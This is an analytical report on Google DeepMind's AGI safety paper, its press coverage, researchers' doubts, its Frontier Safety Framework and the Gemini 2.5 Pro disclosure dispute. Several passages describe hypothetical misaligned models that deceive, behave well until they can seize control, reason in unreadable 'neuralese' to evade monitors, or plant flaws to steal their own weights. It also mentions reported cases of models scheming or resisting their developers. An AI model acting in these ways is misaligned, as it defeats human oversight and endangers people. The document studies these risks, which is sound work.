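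Nolan described "plausible" by 2030 as a slightly longer timeline than those of rival companies. She cited Amodei, who had said he expected AI to surpass people at almost everything within two to three years. The paper gives only a date by which powerful AI might exist, and uses it as a reason to prefer safety measures that a company could put in place quickly. Similarly, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of rain may call rain plausible and take an umbrella without predicting rain. Comparing the two timelines therefore doesn't show who thought AGI was closer.

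The headline also used a lower standard for AGI than the paper did, since matching "human skills" is much easier than matching the top 1% of skilled adults, as the paper requires. The company's own posts had already used a lower standard than the paper's.

In October 2026, Hassabis forecast that AGI was two to three years away, which would put it before 2030. The headline exaggerated the paper in 2025, but it would now slightly understate his view.

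### "Permanently destroy humanity"

Fortune reported that, according to Google DeepMind, human-level AI could "permanently destroy humanity". The phrase comes from a passage in which Google DeepMind's researchers explain what they mean by severe harm. As Nolan quotes them, they wrote that existential risks "that permanently destroy humanity are clear examples of severe harm". A few lines later, they said they expected that AGI could pose a risk of severe harm. Fortune combined the two statements.

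That doesn't quite follow. If a road engineer gives a fatal crash as a clear example of a serious accident, then says a new junction could cause serious accidents, she hasn't warned about deaths in particular, though she hasn't ruled them out. The headline is probably closer to what some of the paper's authors believe than to what they wrote, because Legg had signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Nolan also noted that the paper does not say how AGI might cause extinction and is mostly about ways to reduce the danger.

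### A plan to prevent it

SiliconANGLE went furthest, calling the paper "one of the clearest commitments yet" from the company on AGI safety. Shah and colleagues ask readers to treat their approach as "exploratory", and they do not promise that Google will follow it. Axios reported that Google offered ways to reduce the risks in each of the four areas, but Shah and colleagues put structural risks out of scope. For mistakes, they list only a few precautions, such as releasing systems in stages and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes.

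Commentators who knew the field called the paper a plan too. One of its authors later told critics online that they almost never used the word "plan", because AI safety researchers had given it a special meaning. A critic in that discussion said the paper included no estimate of how likely amplified oversight was to fail, and did not cover what Google would do if it failed or whether it would then be too late for the world to pause.

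The author replied that people elsewhere do not expect this of a plan, and doubted that the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, had a long section on what to do if the United Nations became deadlocked. The critic answered that in 1946 the alternative was obviously that the nuclear arms race would continue. That is a good answer, because hardly anyone outside Google could guess what the company would do if amplified oversight failed, so outsiders cannot judge whether to let it go ahead on that basis.

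### What the company's posts changed

The reassuring version began with Google DeepMind. In the longer of its two posts, Dragan and colleagues do not mention 2030 or extinction, and write only that AGI "could be here within the coming years". They call mistakes "accidents", a word that SiliconANGLE repeated, and they define misalignment without the condition that the AI knows it is causing harm. They promise "a deeper focus" on misuse and misalignment, which plays down the paper's omission of the other two areas.

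They also write that better training can create "AI that can be trusted". The paper calls for a second line of defence because training is expected to leave some gaps. The post also describes that second line and ends by acknowledging "the many challenges that remain open", so a careful reader would not have concluded that Google had solved the problem.

The post is stricter than the paper in one place. Dragan and colleagues write that "even a small possibility of harm must be taken seriously and prevented". No company could do that for every harm, and "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" calls for such precaution only against severe harm. The post also lists spreading inaccurate information among its examples of present-day misuse, though this is far milder than the harms the paper covers. The Decoder then used disinformation as its main example of the misuse that Google wanted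 to prevent.

Google (2025) published a second, two-paragraph post on 3 April that names none of the four areas of risk. Dragan and colleagues had called the paper a starting point for conversations about how to monitor progress towards AGI "and ensure it's developed safely and responsibly". Google's version of the sentence omits the quoted words. The editors may have cut them to save space, since the previous paragraph already says that AGI must be developed responsibly. But someone who read only this post would not have learned what could go wrong, only that AGI was coming and that Google was being responsible about it.

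### The experts' objections, then and now

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told TechCrunch that AGI was too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". The institute's *The AGI Mythology* gives the example of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI meant AI that could create $100 billion in profits. A Google spokesperson replied to Nolan that the paper's approach could "apply to more than one definition of AGI".

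Khlaaf's complaint about the term AGI has grown stronger. In 2026 Brockman and Huang said AGI had arrived while Legg said it hadn't, and no experiment could settle their disagreement until they agreed on a definition. The complaint is weaker as an objection to the paper, because evaluators can test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen or breaks out of a sandbox without deciding whether to call it AGI. Similarly, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did damage whether or not they counted as AGI.

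Matthew Guzdial, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, doubted that AI could improve itself recursively, because nobody had seen evidence of it working. His view was reasonable at the time. In April 2025, OpenAI released PaperBench, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 407* that the best agent scored 21% on average. On a subset of three papers, people with doctoral training in the field scored 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1.

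The broad form of Guzdial's objection is now out of date. By September 2026 Amodei was saying that AI progress had sped up mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A narrower doubt remains about whether this help will compound until humans can no longer control the progress. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" had called that plausible, which was reason enough to prepare for it.

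Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, thought the more realistic danger was that AI would learn from the errors of other AI as its output filled the internet, and that people would believe the results. If such errors had been steadily ruining models, AI should have become less capable, but by 2026 agents were skilled enough to break into other companies' systems. Her worry that people would believe convincing falsehoods holds up better, and she was right that this harm was closer, since chatbots were already giving people false answers in 2025. But it doesn't count against the paper, which deliberately covers only severe risks, "even though other risks are also important".

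Nolan also cited Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic, who held that AI based on language models could not match people across all domains because it lacked common sense and could not learn from a few examples. Hassabis partly agreed at the time. The Decoder reported that he expected AGI to need entirely new architectures, although his own researchers assumed that the current paradigm would continue. Even if Marcus is right, a system that was very good at something like hacking could cause severe harm without matching people at everything.

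Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, made the opposite objection. He told Fortune that the paper was an "admirable effort" but that "much more is needed", because developers were far closer to building superhuman AI than to understanding how to control it. The authors would probably accept much of this, since they describe many of their methods as unfinished. But Aguirre also cited them as indicating that AGI could arrive "at almost any time", which goes further than they did.

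### How specialists read it

Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, found "nothing too surprising" in the paper. He compared its approach to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but are safer stacked together, and thought the other leading developers were doing much the same. He was struck by how strange this would sound in any other industry. He imagined Ford announcing that its cars might one day decide to run over crowds and that this was "a long-term research challenge", and a worried customer then finding that Chrysler had the same problem.

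Clark praised Google DeepMind for its honesty and was puzzled that such admissions drew so little attention. He co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Google DeepMind, but the news reports support him to some extent. Fortune mentioned the end of humanity in its headline, but then described the company's strategy as focused on preventing misuse, so its readers would have learned little about the risk of the AI itself acting as an adversary.

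Zvi Mowshowitz wrote a much longer critique, *On Google's Safety Plan*. He praised the company for publishing its assumptions, then drew attention to one outside the main list, that dangerous abilities will first appear in frontier models from large, centralised developers. If someone could get such abilities by combining several ordinary components, safeguards on any one component would achieve little, because an attacker could rebuild it without the safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges this.

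Mowshowitz was more worried about the continuity assumption. He accepted that it made sense to plan mostly for gradual progress, but wanted at least a rough plan for a sudden jump inside Google's own laboratory. The company would have to decide beforehand who could raise the alarm and what would happen next, because the pressure not to raise it would be intense.

He was close to despair about amplified oversight, and thought that having AI find flaws in other AI's answers fell far short of giving people a full understanding of them. But he also suggested a useful experiment in which people who have never learned to program judge difficult code with an AI's help. Unlike judges in the debate studies who only lacked access to a text, these people would lack the skill as well, which is closer to the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system.

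Shah's announcement to other safety researchers was mostly a copy of the paper's ten-page summary, so they saw the assumptions and limitations that most news readers did not. One reader replied that safety at Google DeepMind was limited less by the quality of the safety team's ideas than by the leadership's willingness to accept moderate sacrifices, and thought the same was true of Anthropic. Shah gave a partly similar account a year later. According to Wiblin's summary, the main difficulty for Shah's team is now getting obviously useful measures into place within a complicated organisation, rather than finding the ideal approach.

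Another reader asked whether the company would commit to halting its frontier research if it could not make a robust safety case, and whether the safety team could veto a system it thought unsafe. The paper does not answer either question. A third reader thought good safety work could achieve a great deal even if both answers were no.

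## What DeepMind's safety researchers say they do not know

One specialist who read the April 2025 paper suspected that Google's leaders limit its safety work more than a shortage of ideas does. A related suspicion is that the leaders sound confident about alignment while the researchers who work on it do not. Testing this requires comparing statements on the same question from about the same time, because researchers change their minds as models improve. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk, and Shah told 80,000 Hours that when the survey asked what had changed their views on safety, all but one named an advance in AI's abilities, such as GPT-4.

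### Legg's "obvious thing"

The most detailed claim by a leader that alignment can be solved is three years old. In *System Two Safety*, a short talk given in December 2023, Legg (2023) suggested that the best way to build a safe AGI might be to "do the obvious thing". He set the modest target that a safe AGI should be at least as ethical as a competent, highly ethical person, who would not turn the world into paperclips.

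He argued that any such system needs a good model of the world, reliable reasoning and a clear specification of the values it should follow. Without the first two, a powerful agent would make mistakes that no competent person would. He thought future models might reach human level on both within a few years, though this was "not a given". He thought the specification "isn't too hard" if people want fairly normal human values. A model trained on human writing has already learned many ethical outlooks, and the ordinary ones are common in that writing, so developers only have to point the model towards them.

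With all three in place, developers would make the agent deliberate before it acts. Suppose a company tells an agent to increase its bank balance. The agent lists its options, which might include chasing unpaid bills and stealing from a supplier. It predicts the results of each, judges them by the values it has been given, and chooses to chase the bills. Legg named the idea after System 2, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thought.

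In an interview the same year, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel pressed Legg on the third requirement. He asked how developers would know which ethics a model was following, since a model that has read Mao also understands Maoist ethics. Legg said they would have to specify the principles and then check that the system followed them. Patel asked whether rewarding a model whenever it seemed ethical might teach it to deceive. Legg agreed that this kind of training had "some dangerous aspects" and preferred to check the model's reasoning. He said people would question the system at length about ethics before release and keep reviewing its decisions afterwards.

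Patel's objection is good. A con artist may understand decency very well, and a model could likewise describe the right values perfectly while pursuing something else. Legg also argued that a system that always acts on good values would not undermine them, but this helps only once the system has those values. He makes a reasonable case in his talk that the three properties are necessary. But when he says they would be enough if "fully satisfied", he assumes developers have already made the model follow the values they specified, which is most of the alignment problem.

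Legg didn't claim to have proved otherwise. He called the idea "slightly naive" in the interview and said it was his own view, not Google DeepMind's. In the talk he asked anyone who thought it was terrible to come and tell him why. When Patel asked in the interview what might delay AGI beyond 2028, Legg said "all the problems are likely solvable with a number of years of research", but he was talking about building AGI, not aligning it.

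In 2023 Legg told Patel that trying to contain a very capable system was "probably not a winning strategy", and that the system had to be ethical from the start. He endorsed a more cautious position in April 2025, when he co-signed the technical safety paper, whose second line of defence is meant to contain a misaligned model. The company's June 2026 plan develops that defence further.

### An optimist with a long list of unknowns

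Hassabis writes in his July 2026 essay that people can deal with the technical risks if they take enough time, but that they currently aren't doing so.

Shah is more optimistic than Hassabis in one respect. He expects that ordinary alignment methods will probably prevent catastrophic misalignment, and his forecast doesn't depend on the industry slowing down. The two forecasts differ somewhat in scope, since Hassabis counts misuse among the technical risks. Still, Shah is the head of alignment and gives one of the most hopeful forecasts at the company, so its safety staff are not necessarily more pessimistic than its executives.

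Part of the explanation is that Shah is unimpressed by the evidence on the other side. He has looked into the published cases of models scheming and finds that in most of them the model doesn't behave like a competent system with ambitious goals of its own. In some, the model seems to be playing an inept science-fiction villain. In others, it resists its developers to avoid helping with something harmful, and he thinks it is debatable whether that counts as misalignment.

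In making this forecast, he does not claim to know how to align a superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours that it would be "sheer hubris" to think anyone had worked out every problem in advance, and that he was sure his team had not even identified them all. The team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. He says that if it isn't ready for the problems it expects in that period, the possible responses include slowing down, pausing development or going to governments.

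Shah gives a deliberately strange example of a distant problem, one he doesn't think anyone needs to solve yet. In some puzzles about what a mind should conclude from its own existence, the right answer depends on who is asking. A perfectly aligned AI might therefore correctly reach different beliefs from a human with the same evidence, and people would have to decide whether to let it do that research for them.

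Two of the other gaps are closer to the company's present work. At some point models will become strong enough to take control from people, and safety methods that worked before then will have to keep working afterward. A misaligned model that could roughly estimate when that point would come could behave well until then. Shah thinks researchers can prepare by studying the underlying problems now, such as how to oversee work that people struggle to judge, but they can't test in advance whether the methods will still work after that point.

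Shah also limits the assumption of continuity, on which much of the April 2025 paper depends, to models' abilities. He expects these to change fairly smoothly from one model to the next, but a model's motives depend on the details of post-training, where small changes can have large effects. If last month's model couldn't help build a weapon, this month's probably can't help much either, but last month's model being honest is weaker evidence that this month's is. Shah would therefore test each new model again whenever the case for its safety depends on its good behaviour.

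### A tool that lost to a simpler one

The company's interpretability researchers have tried to find bad motives inside the model, and in 2025 they reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a tool they had worked on for some time. The tool splits a model's activity into readable features. A model's internal state at any moment is a list of thousands of numbers, each of which plays a part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. The hope is that each nonzero entry stands for one concept that a person can name, and that deception might be among them.

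In March 2025 the team, which Neel Nanda leads, published a test of the tool on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt the detector had not seen in training. The researchers compared the autoencoder's features with an ordinary probe, a much simpler tool.

The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used only one of the autoencoder's features could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts but was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder on chat conversations closed about half the gap. The team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, though it didn't call them useless.

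The probe's success is useful to anyone who wants a misuse monitor that takes little compute. It is less helpful for misalignment, because a probe learns from labelled examples. Researchers can easily collect thousands of harmful requests, but they have no collection of examples of highly capable models deceiving people for reasons of their own. Sparse autoencoders were attractive partly because they might reveal a concept that nobody had thought to label. Researchers who had worked on them moved more of their time to other work because of the result, though one test on one task doesn't show that sparse autoencoders will never reveal such a concept.

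Two months later Nanda argued in a personal essay that interpretability, on its current path, would not reliably detect deception in very capable systems. Finding signs of deception in a model would tell researchers something important, but the tools give only an approximate picture and may miss signs that are there. Nanda thought methods based only on behaviour had serious limits too, and still wanted interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards.

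There is no apparent disagreement between the safety researchers and DeepMind's leaders on this question. Legg was a co-author of the April 2025 paper, published a month earlier, which described interpretability as "very far" from giving developers the confidence they would need.

### How long people can read a model's reasoning

Researchers can't yet read a model's internal state reliably, but they can read what it writes while it works. Legg's idea of checking an agent's reasoning relies on this, although he proposed it before models routinely reasoned at length in text. In September 2026 Shah and Dragan argued for protecting this ability in *The case for reasoning transparency*, their essay for the DeepMind Institute. They describe the chain of thought as a window into a model's reasoning, and write that "we must strive to keep that window open".

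Their subject was already in the news, because The Information had reported at the start of that month that OpenAI built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". "Neuralese" is the nickname for reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers and never puts into words.

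Shah had explained the technical issue in his 80,000 Hours interview, recorded around the end of 2025. Almost all large language models are transformers, which pass information upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a high layer can return to a low one only if the model writes it down as a word and reads it back. Shah calls the number of consecutive steps a model can take without writing anything its "opaque serial depth", which is small in a transformer.

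Suppose a model can take 100 steps in a row before it has to write, and a problem needs 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before. The model has to write at least nine intermediate notes before its answer, which a monitor can read. An architecture that passed information through the same layers many times would raise the limit. If the model could take 1,000 steps internally, it could solve the problem without writing any notes.

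Shah gave an economic reason to expect the limit to stay low. The chips that train models are fast because they do a huge number of calculations at once, and long chains of steps that each depend on the last would waste that advantage. He also expected the notes to stay readable. Models learn mostly from human writing, so they are "born speaking English", and later reinforcement learning is too inefficient to teach them a new language. He cited research by Nanda and others which found that much of reasoning training only teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has.

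Wiblin asked about a halfway case, in which developers feed all the candidate words back into the model with their probabilities, instead of having it pick one at each step and discard the rest as usual. Shah would rather they didn't, but he thought people could still follow the model's reasoning by looking at its two or so most likely words. To check what they were missing, they could delete every other candidate and see whether the model did just as well. If it did, the unlikely words probably didn't contain a second line of thought. He conceded that with enough training a model could come to use those probabilities as a code that people can't read.

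His median estimate was that this kind of monitoring would remain useful for four or five years, which was optimistic at the time. When he asked a conference audience whether it would last even two years (he thought he might have said one), the audience was divided.

The news about Astra weakens the economic part of Shah's argument. If the report is right, a leading developer found it worthwhile to give up some readability less than a year after he described the strong incentives against it. The news doesn't refute him, because his argument was about transformers and he allowed for other designs. Shah had also said that a limit on opaque serial depth would work better as an industry standard than as one company's rule. Google could keep Gemini readable without such a standard, but it might then have to accept a weaker model than its rivals'.

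The depth argument is also limited to plans that take a lot of reasoning, such as copying a model's weights out of a well-guarded data centre. A model may need only a few steps to decide to leave a flaw in code, and it could take those steps without writing out any reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that advanced models may learn to hide their intentions deliberately. The forum wants developers to publish tests of how clear and faithful their models' reasoning is, and to treat monitoring as one layer of protection among several.

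Leaders and safety researchers at DeepMind signed the same paper in July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which calls the method imperfect and possibly fragile. The signatories included Legg, Dragan, Dafoe, Victoria Krakovna and David Lindner, along with OpenAI's chief scientist. The paper asked developers to report this kind of loss of readability, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* when the argument over OpenAI's own model began.

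Shah's estimate of four or five years from the end of 2025 means that people would lose their best view of a model's reasoning around the end of 2029 or 2030. Hassabis's October forecast puts AGI between late 2028 and late 2029. If both are right, the loss will come at about the time AGI arrives, when people most need that view, or within about two years afterwards. Shah's figure is a median, so he sees an even chance that it happens sooner. He says his team is already working on what to do next, mainly broader controls on what a model can do.

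### Chughtai's warning

Bilal Chughtai was a safety and alignment research engineer at Google DeepMind until July 2026. On 14 September he posted on X that he sincerely thought AI could "kill us all" and that people might not have much time left to prevent it, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026). The post came days after Coxon's resignation and two days after Amodei's call to slow down. The News International's *Former Google DeepMind researcher warns autonomous AI could wipe out humanity* (2026) reports that Chughtai, too, wanted a coordinated global slowdown.

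Headlines focused on the first of Chughtai's two statements, but his former employers had said much the same. Hassabis and Legg signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to spend his career working on it. Chughtai's second statement, about time, is closer to a criticism of the company, though it also resembles Hassabis's complaint that the field isn't giving itself enough time.

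He also wrote that he had watched AI develop from inside Google and was very worried about its default path. 凤凰网, relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that he remained optimistic that people could still make AI safe and that his next job would be about doing so. He now works at BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people in AI safety.

A second researcher, Josh Engels, left at around the same time and warned that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years, according to *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Alex Turner, who writes as turntrout, resigned over a separate issue, military sales, as he explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Google had not replied to Bloomberg when the story about Chughtai came out, and it doesn't seem to have answered him publicly since.

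The laboratory's other departures should not be read the same way. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs* (2026), the company hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the spring of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so most took jobs with rivals that are building the same technology. Some may have preferred Anthropic's approach to safety, but the figures don't show how many.

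### Comparing like with like

| Question | Leader | Researcher | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI kill everyone? | Hassabis and Legg, 2023: a global priority | Chughtai, 2026: it has the potential to | Little, though three years apart |
| Will alignment succeed? | Hassabis, July 2026: yes, given time that the field isn't taking | Shah, interview published June 2026: catastrophe probably won't happen | The researcher is more hopeful |
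| Can interpretability vouch for a model? | Legg, April 2025: "very far" from it | Nanda, May 2025: not reliably | No |
| Can people rely on reading a model's reasoning? | Legg, July 2025: imperfect, perhaps fragile | Dragan, Krakovna and others, same paper | No |
| Is the present course safe enough? | Hassabis, July 2026: developers need more time | Chughtai, September 2026: time may be running out | In urgency more than in kind |

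This comparison doesn't support the simple suspicion that confident leaders are overruling worried scientists. Hassabis and Legg usually discuss whether the problem can be solved at all, while the researchers usually report whether a particular tool worked. Both groups can be right, since a problem may be solvable even if one tool for solving it fails. But people who hear only the leaders may think a solution is closer than it is, and far more people hear Hassabis than read a post about sparse autoencoders.

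Audience explains some of the remaining difference. Legg hedged in a talk to people who could critique the idea in detail. Hassabis wrote his July essay to win support for a standards body, and "solvable, given time" suits that purpose because nobody would set up such a body for a hopeless or easy problem. The claim may still be sincere, but his emphasis is weak evidence of how hard he thinks the problem is.

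It is harder to judge how freely the researchers can speak. Shah says that Google's managers worry about everything the company says it is doing, and Chughtai issued his warning only after he had left, so the silence of current staff doesn't show that they disagree with him. But the company's researchers published the failure of their own tool, and Nanda could say publicly that his field would not deliver what many people hoped for. Google evidently tolerates doubts about methods. It is less clear how it would treat an employee who publicly doubted whether the company should continue. Shah also worries about pressure from outside the company. He says that the more a company has to make a show of its commitment to safety, the less freely he can say which measures he thinks matter.

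The clearest real disagreement is between safety researchers. Shah doesn't expect catastrophe by default, while Chughtai is very worried about the default outcome. They may mean different things by "default". Shah's forecast is about misalignment, and he is much less hopeful about governance, which Chughtai presumably includes. But Chughtai and Engels had recently worked on an interpretability study that Shah and Nanda advised, so they had ample access to the evidence Shah had seen.

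Shah says it would change his mind if the company's monitors caught a model planting a security flaw so that it could later steal its own weights. He would take that very seriously, and he thinks many others would too, but he considers it quite plausible that no such case will ever turn up. He also thinks this kind of evidence is the best route to a global pause if one is ever needed, because the main obstacle is that people don't agree that AI is likely to take over. For now he believes that each next step in scaling is safe, though he thinks that might change at some point. His approach depends on the evidence arriving while there is still time to act on it, and Chughtai thinks that time may be running out.

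## Model releases compared with the company's safety commitments

Shah's belief that each next step in scaling is safe matters in practice when Google has to decide whether to release a stronger Gemini model. Google has had published rules for that decision since May 2024, when it also promised governments in Seoul that it would assess its models' risks and be open about how it did so. Outsiders can compare these commitments with the dates and documents of each release, though they can't check Shah's belief directly.

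### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google first identifies ways a model might contribute to severe harm, such as helping a small group make a biological weapon. It then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so, and calls that minimum a critical capability level. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has five of these levels and recommends how securely developers should guard the model's weights for each one.

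| Area | A model reaches the critical level when it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber attacks | helps enough with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on that scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with similar harm | Level 2+ |
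| AI research: acceleration | has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Level 3 |
| AI research: automation | can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

The security levels come from a 1-to-5 scale by RAND, an American research organisation. Google added level 2+, which covers threats from insiders and well-resourced criminals, with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Google accepts that a foreign state might want to steal a model that is very good at hacking, but it thinks stronger protection would hold back innovation too much.

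Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations to find out how close a model is to a critical level. It also sets an alert threshold a little below each level, so that it is warned before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would reach the cyber level if it could solve ten of twelve hard hacking tasks, and that the alert threshold is seven. If a new model solves eight, Google has to assess how near the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. Most plans would consist of safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its conversations and verifying users' identities.

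If Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include raising the alert threshold, say from seven to nine. That can be sensible, since an alert that keeps going off for harmless models is not much use. But a company in a hurry would also want to raise the threshold, and outsiders could tell which motive was behind the change only by seeing the reasons for it.

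If the model reaches the critical level, Google has to write a safety case, and an internal body has to accept it before general release.

Version 3.1 added a lower kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, for harm that would be "significant but not severe". One of the two tracked levels covers weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second when it can discover enough about its surroundings, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google must then periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including in risky uses inside the company. This part of the rules is the closest to Shah's work. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, calls this arguably the most important tracked level to get right, but says that the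 definition is vague and that it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the level.

### Four versions in 23 months

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework appeared on 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Google said then that it aimed to test its models each time their effective computing power grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning.

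Version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, recommended security levels for particular thresholds and added an approach to deceptive alignment. AiNews reported that Version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, added the critical level for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had also sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling.

Version 3.1 came out on 17 April 2026. Besides adding the tracked levels, it raised the recommended security for the three misuse thresholds. It also stopped treating misalignment as exploratory and moved it into a joint section with AI research. According to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026), version 3.1 was still the newest version on 23 September, a week before Google announced Gemini 4.

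The rules now cover more dangers, and cover some of them earlier, but they no longer set fixed testing intervals. Google now assesses models "as appropriate" during development and requires a full assessment only before a new frontier model's first release outside the company. The old intervals were only an aim, but an outsider could in principle have checked whether Google had kept to them, which isn't possible with "as appropriate".

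### What Google has to do and what it can decide

Apart from the safety case, the full assessment is the firmest duty in version 3.1. It doesn't apply to low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the internal body accepts the risk. Later versions of a model get another full assessment only if they are materially more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model acceptable.

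Almost everything else depends on what counts as "acceptable", which Google does not define with a number. Google says that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" and that it balances safety with innovation. Neither is unreasonable, given how little the April 2025 paper could offer on estimating overall risk.

A more troubling factor that Google may weigh is what its rivals have already released. If a rival sells a model that helps hackers as much as Google's new one would, and has weaker safeguards, Google may count that in favour of releasing its own, because hackers would gain little that they didn't already have. This reasoning is correct for a single release. But the rival can then apply it to its next model, with Google's as the comparison, and the acceptable level of risk could rise with every release even if each company follows its rules. DeepMind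 had reasoned in a similar way about publishing Chinchilla.

The security levels are recommendations too. Google can use a lower level if its protection matches what other companies give similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

When a model crosses a critical capability level, Google can't release it to the public until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. For the two AI research levels, the same rule applies to risky uses inside the company. Training can continue, because Google requires the deployment safeguards for release but not for "further development", which depends only on the security of the weights. No result in the framework would by itself require Google to stop building a more capable model.

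The GovAI reviewer likes version 3.1 overall, especially the tracked levels and the stricter security, but finds the new governance section thin because it names nobody who can block a release. The reviewer also complains that Google does not say when outside experts would be involved or what they would see. GovAI is Dafoe's old research centre, so the criticism comes from people fairly well disposed to the company.

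### What Google promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

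The companies also promised to tell the public how they were carrying out these commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They said they would explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics took part in assessing the risks.

Google met the deadline for a framework, having published one before the summit and updated it six days before the Paris meeting began. Its thresholds match the commitments less closely. A critical capability level marks the point at which a model might be dangerous without safeguards, and Google decides case by case whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The larger gap concerns the promise not to develop a model whose risks can't be contained. Version 3.1 of the framework has a procedure for not releasing such a model, but none for abandoning its development. The promise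 still stands, and Google might well abandon such a model anyway.

The Seoul text sets no deadline for telling the public about a particular model. That omission became important ten months later.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days, Google opened the model to free users of the Gemini app. It did not publish a model card with the release, explaining that the release was "experimental" and that it had already tested the model for safety.

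On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported critics' view that Google had broken its word twice, once in Seoul and once at a White House meeting in July 2023. At the White House, Google and other companies had promised to publish reports, including the results of safety evaluations, for all significant new models more powerful than the existing frontier. When Fortune asked whether Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had examined this one, Google did not answer directly, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. (PauseAI campaigns for a halt to frontier development.)

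Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, 22 days after releasing the model. The card did not mention outside testing. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called it "meager", and Fortune's story on his criticism compared its length and detail with those of Meta's Llama 4 card. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. It told Fortune that it would publish a fuller report "once per model family". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) scheduled that report for when the 2.5 series became generally available, which happened on 17 June, 84 days after the model's first release.

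Bankston saw a problem with publishing one report per model family. A version that Google fine-tunes for coding or hacking can behave very differently from the original model, and under this policy Google might never publish test results for that version.

In an August 2025 open letter organised by PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to state for every release which governments and independent testers had examined the model, and when.

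In reply, Google told TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those from Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks by the AI Security Institute and others. It now named some of the testers, including Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. But it said it had given the AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the March release.

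Google did not clearly breach the Seoul commitment on outside evaluations by releasing the model before the British institute had seen it, because signatories promised only to consider such evaluations "as appropriate". Its conduct is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitment to public transparency. That commitment has no deadline, but most people would not consider a company transparent if it told the public nothing about its risk assessment for the first three weeks after a model's public release. The White House commitment is the clearest of the three because it called for a report on each frontier model, and Google could hardly deny that the model was at the frontier while promoting its lead over others.

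The "experimental" label was the weakest part of Google's defence, since a model can do the same harm whatever its maker calls it. Google has in effect accepted the parliamentarians' first request. Version 3.1 counts any release to people outside Google as an external deployment and exempts only small, private ones, so a public "experimental" release would now need a full assessment first.

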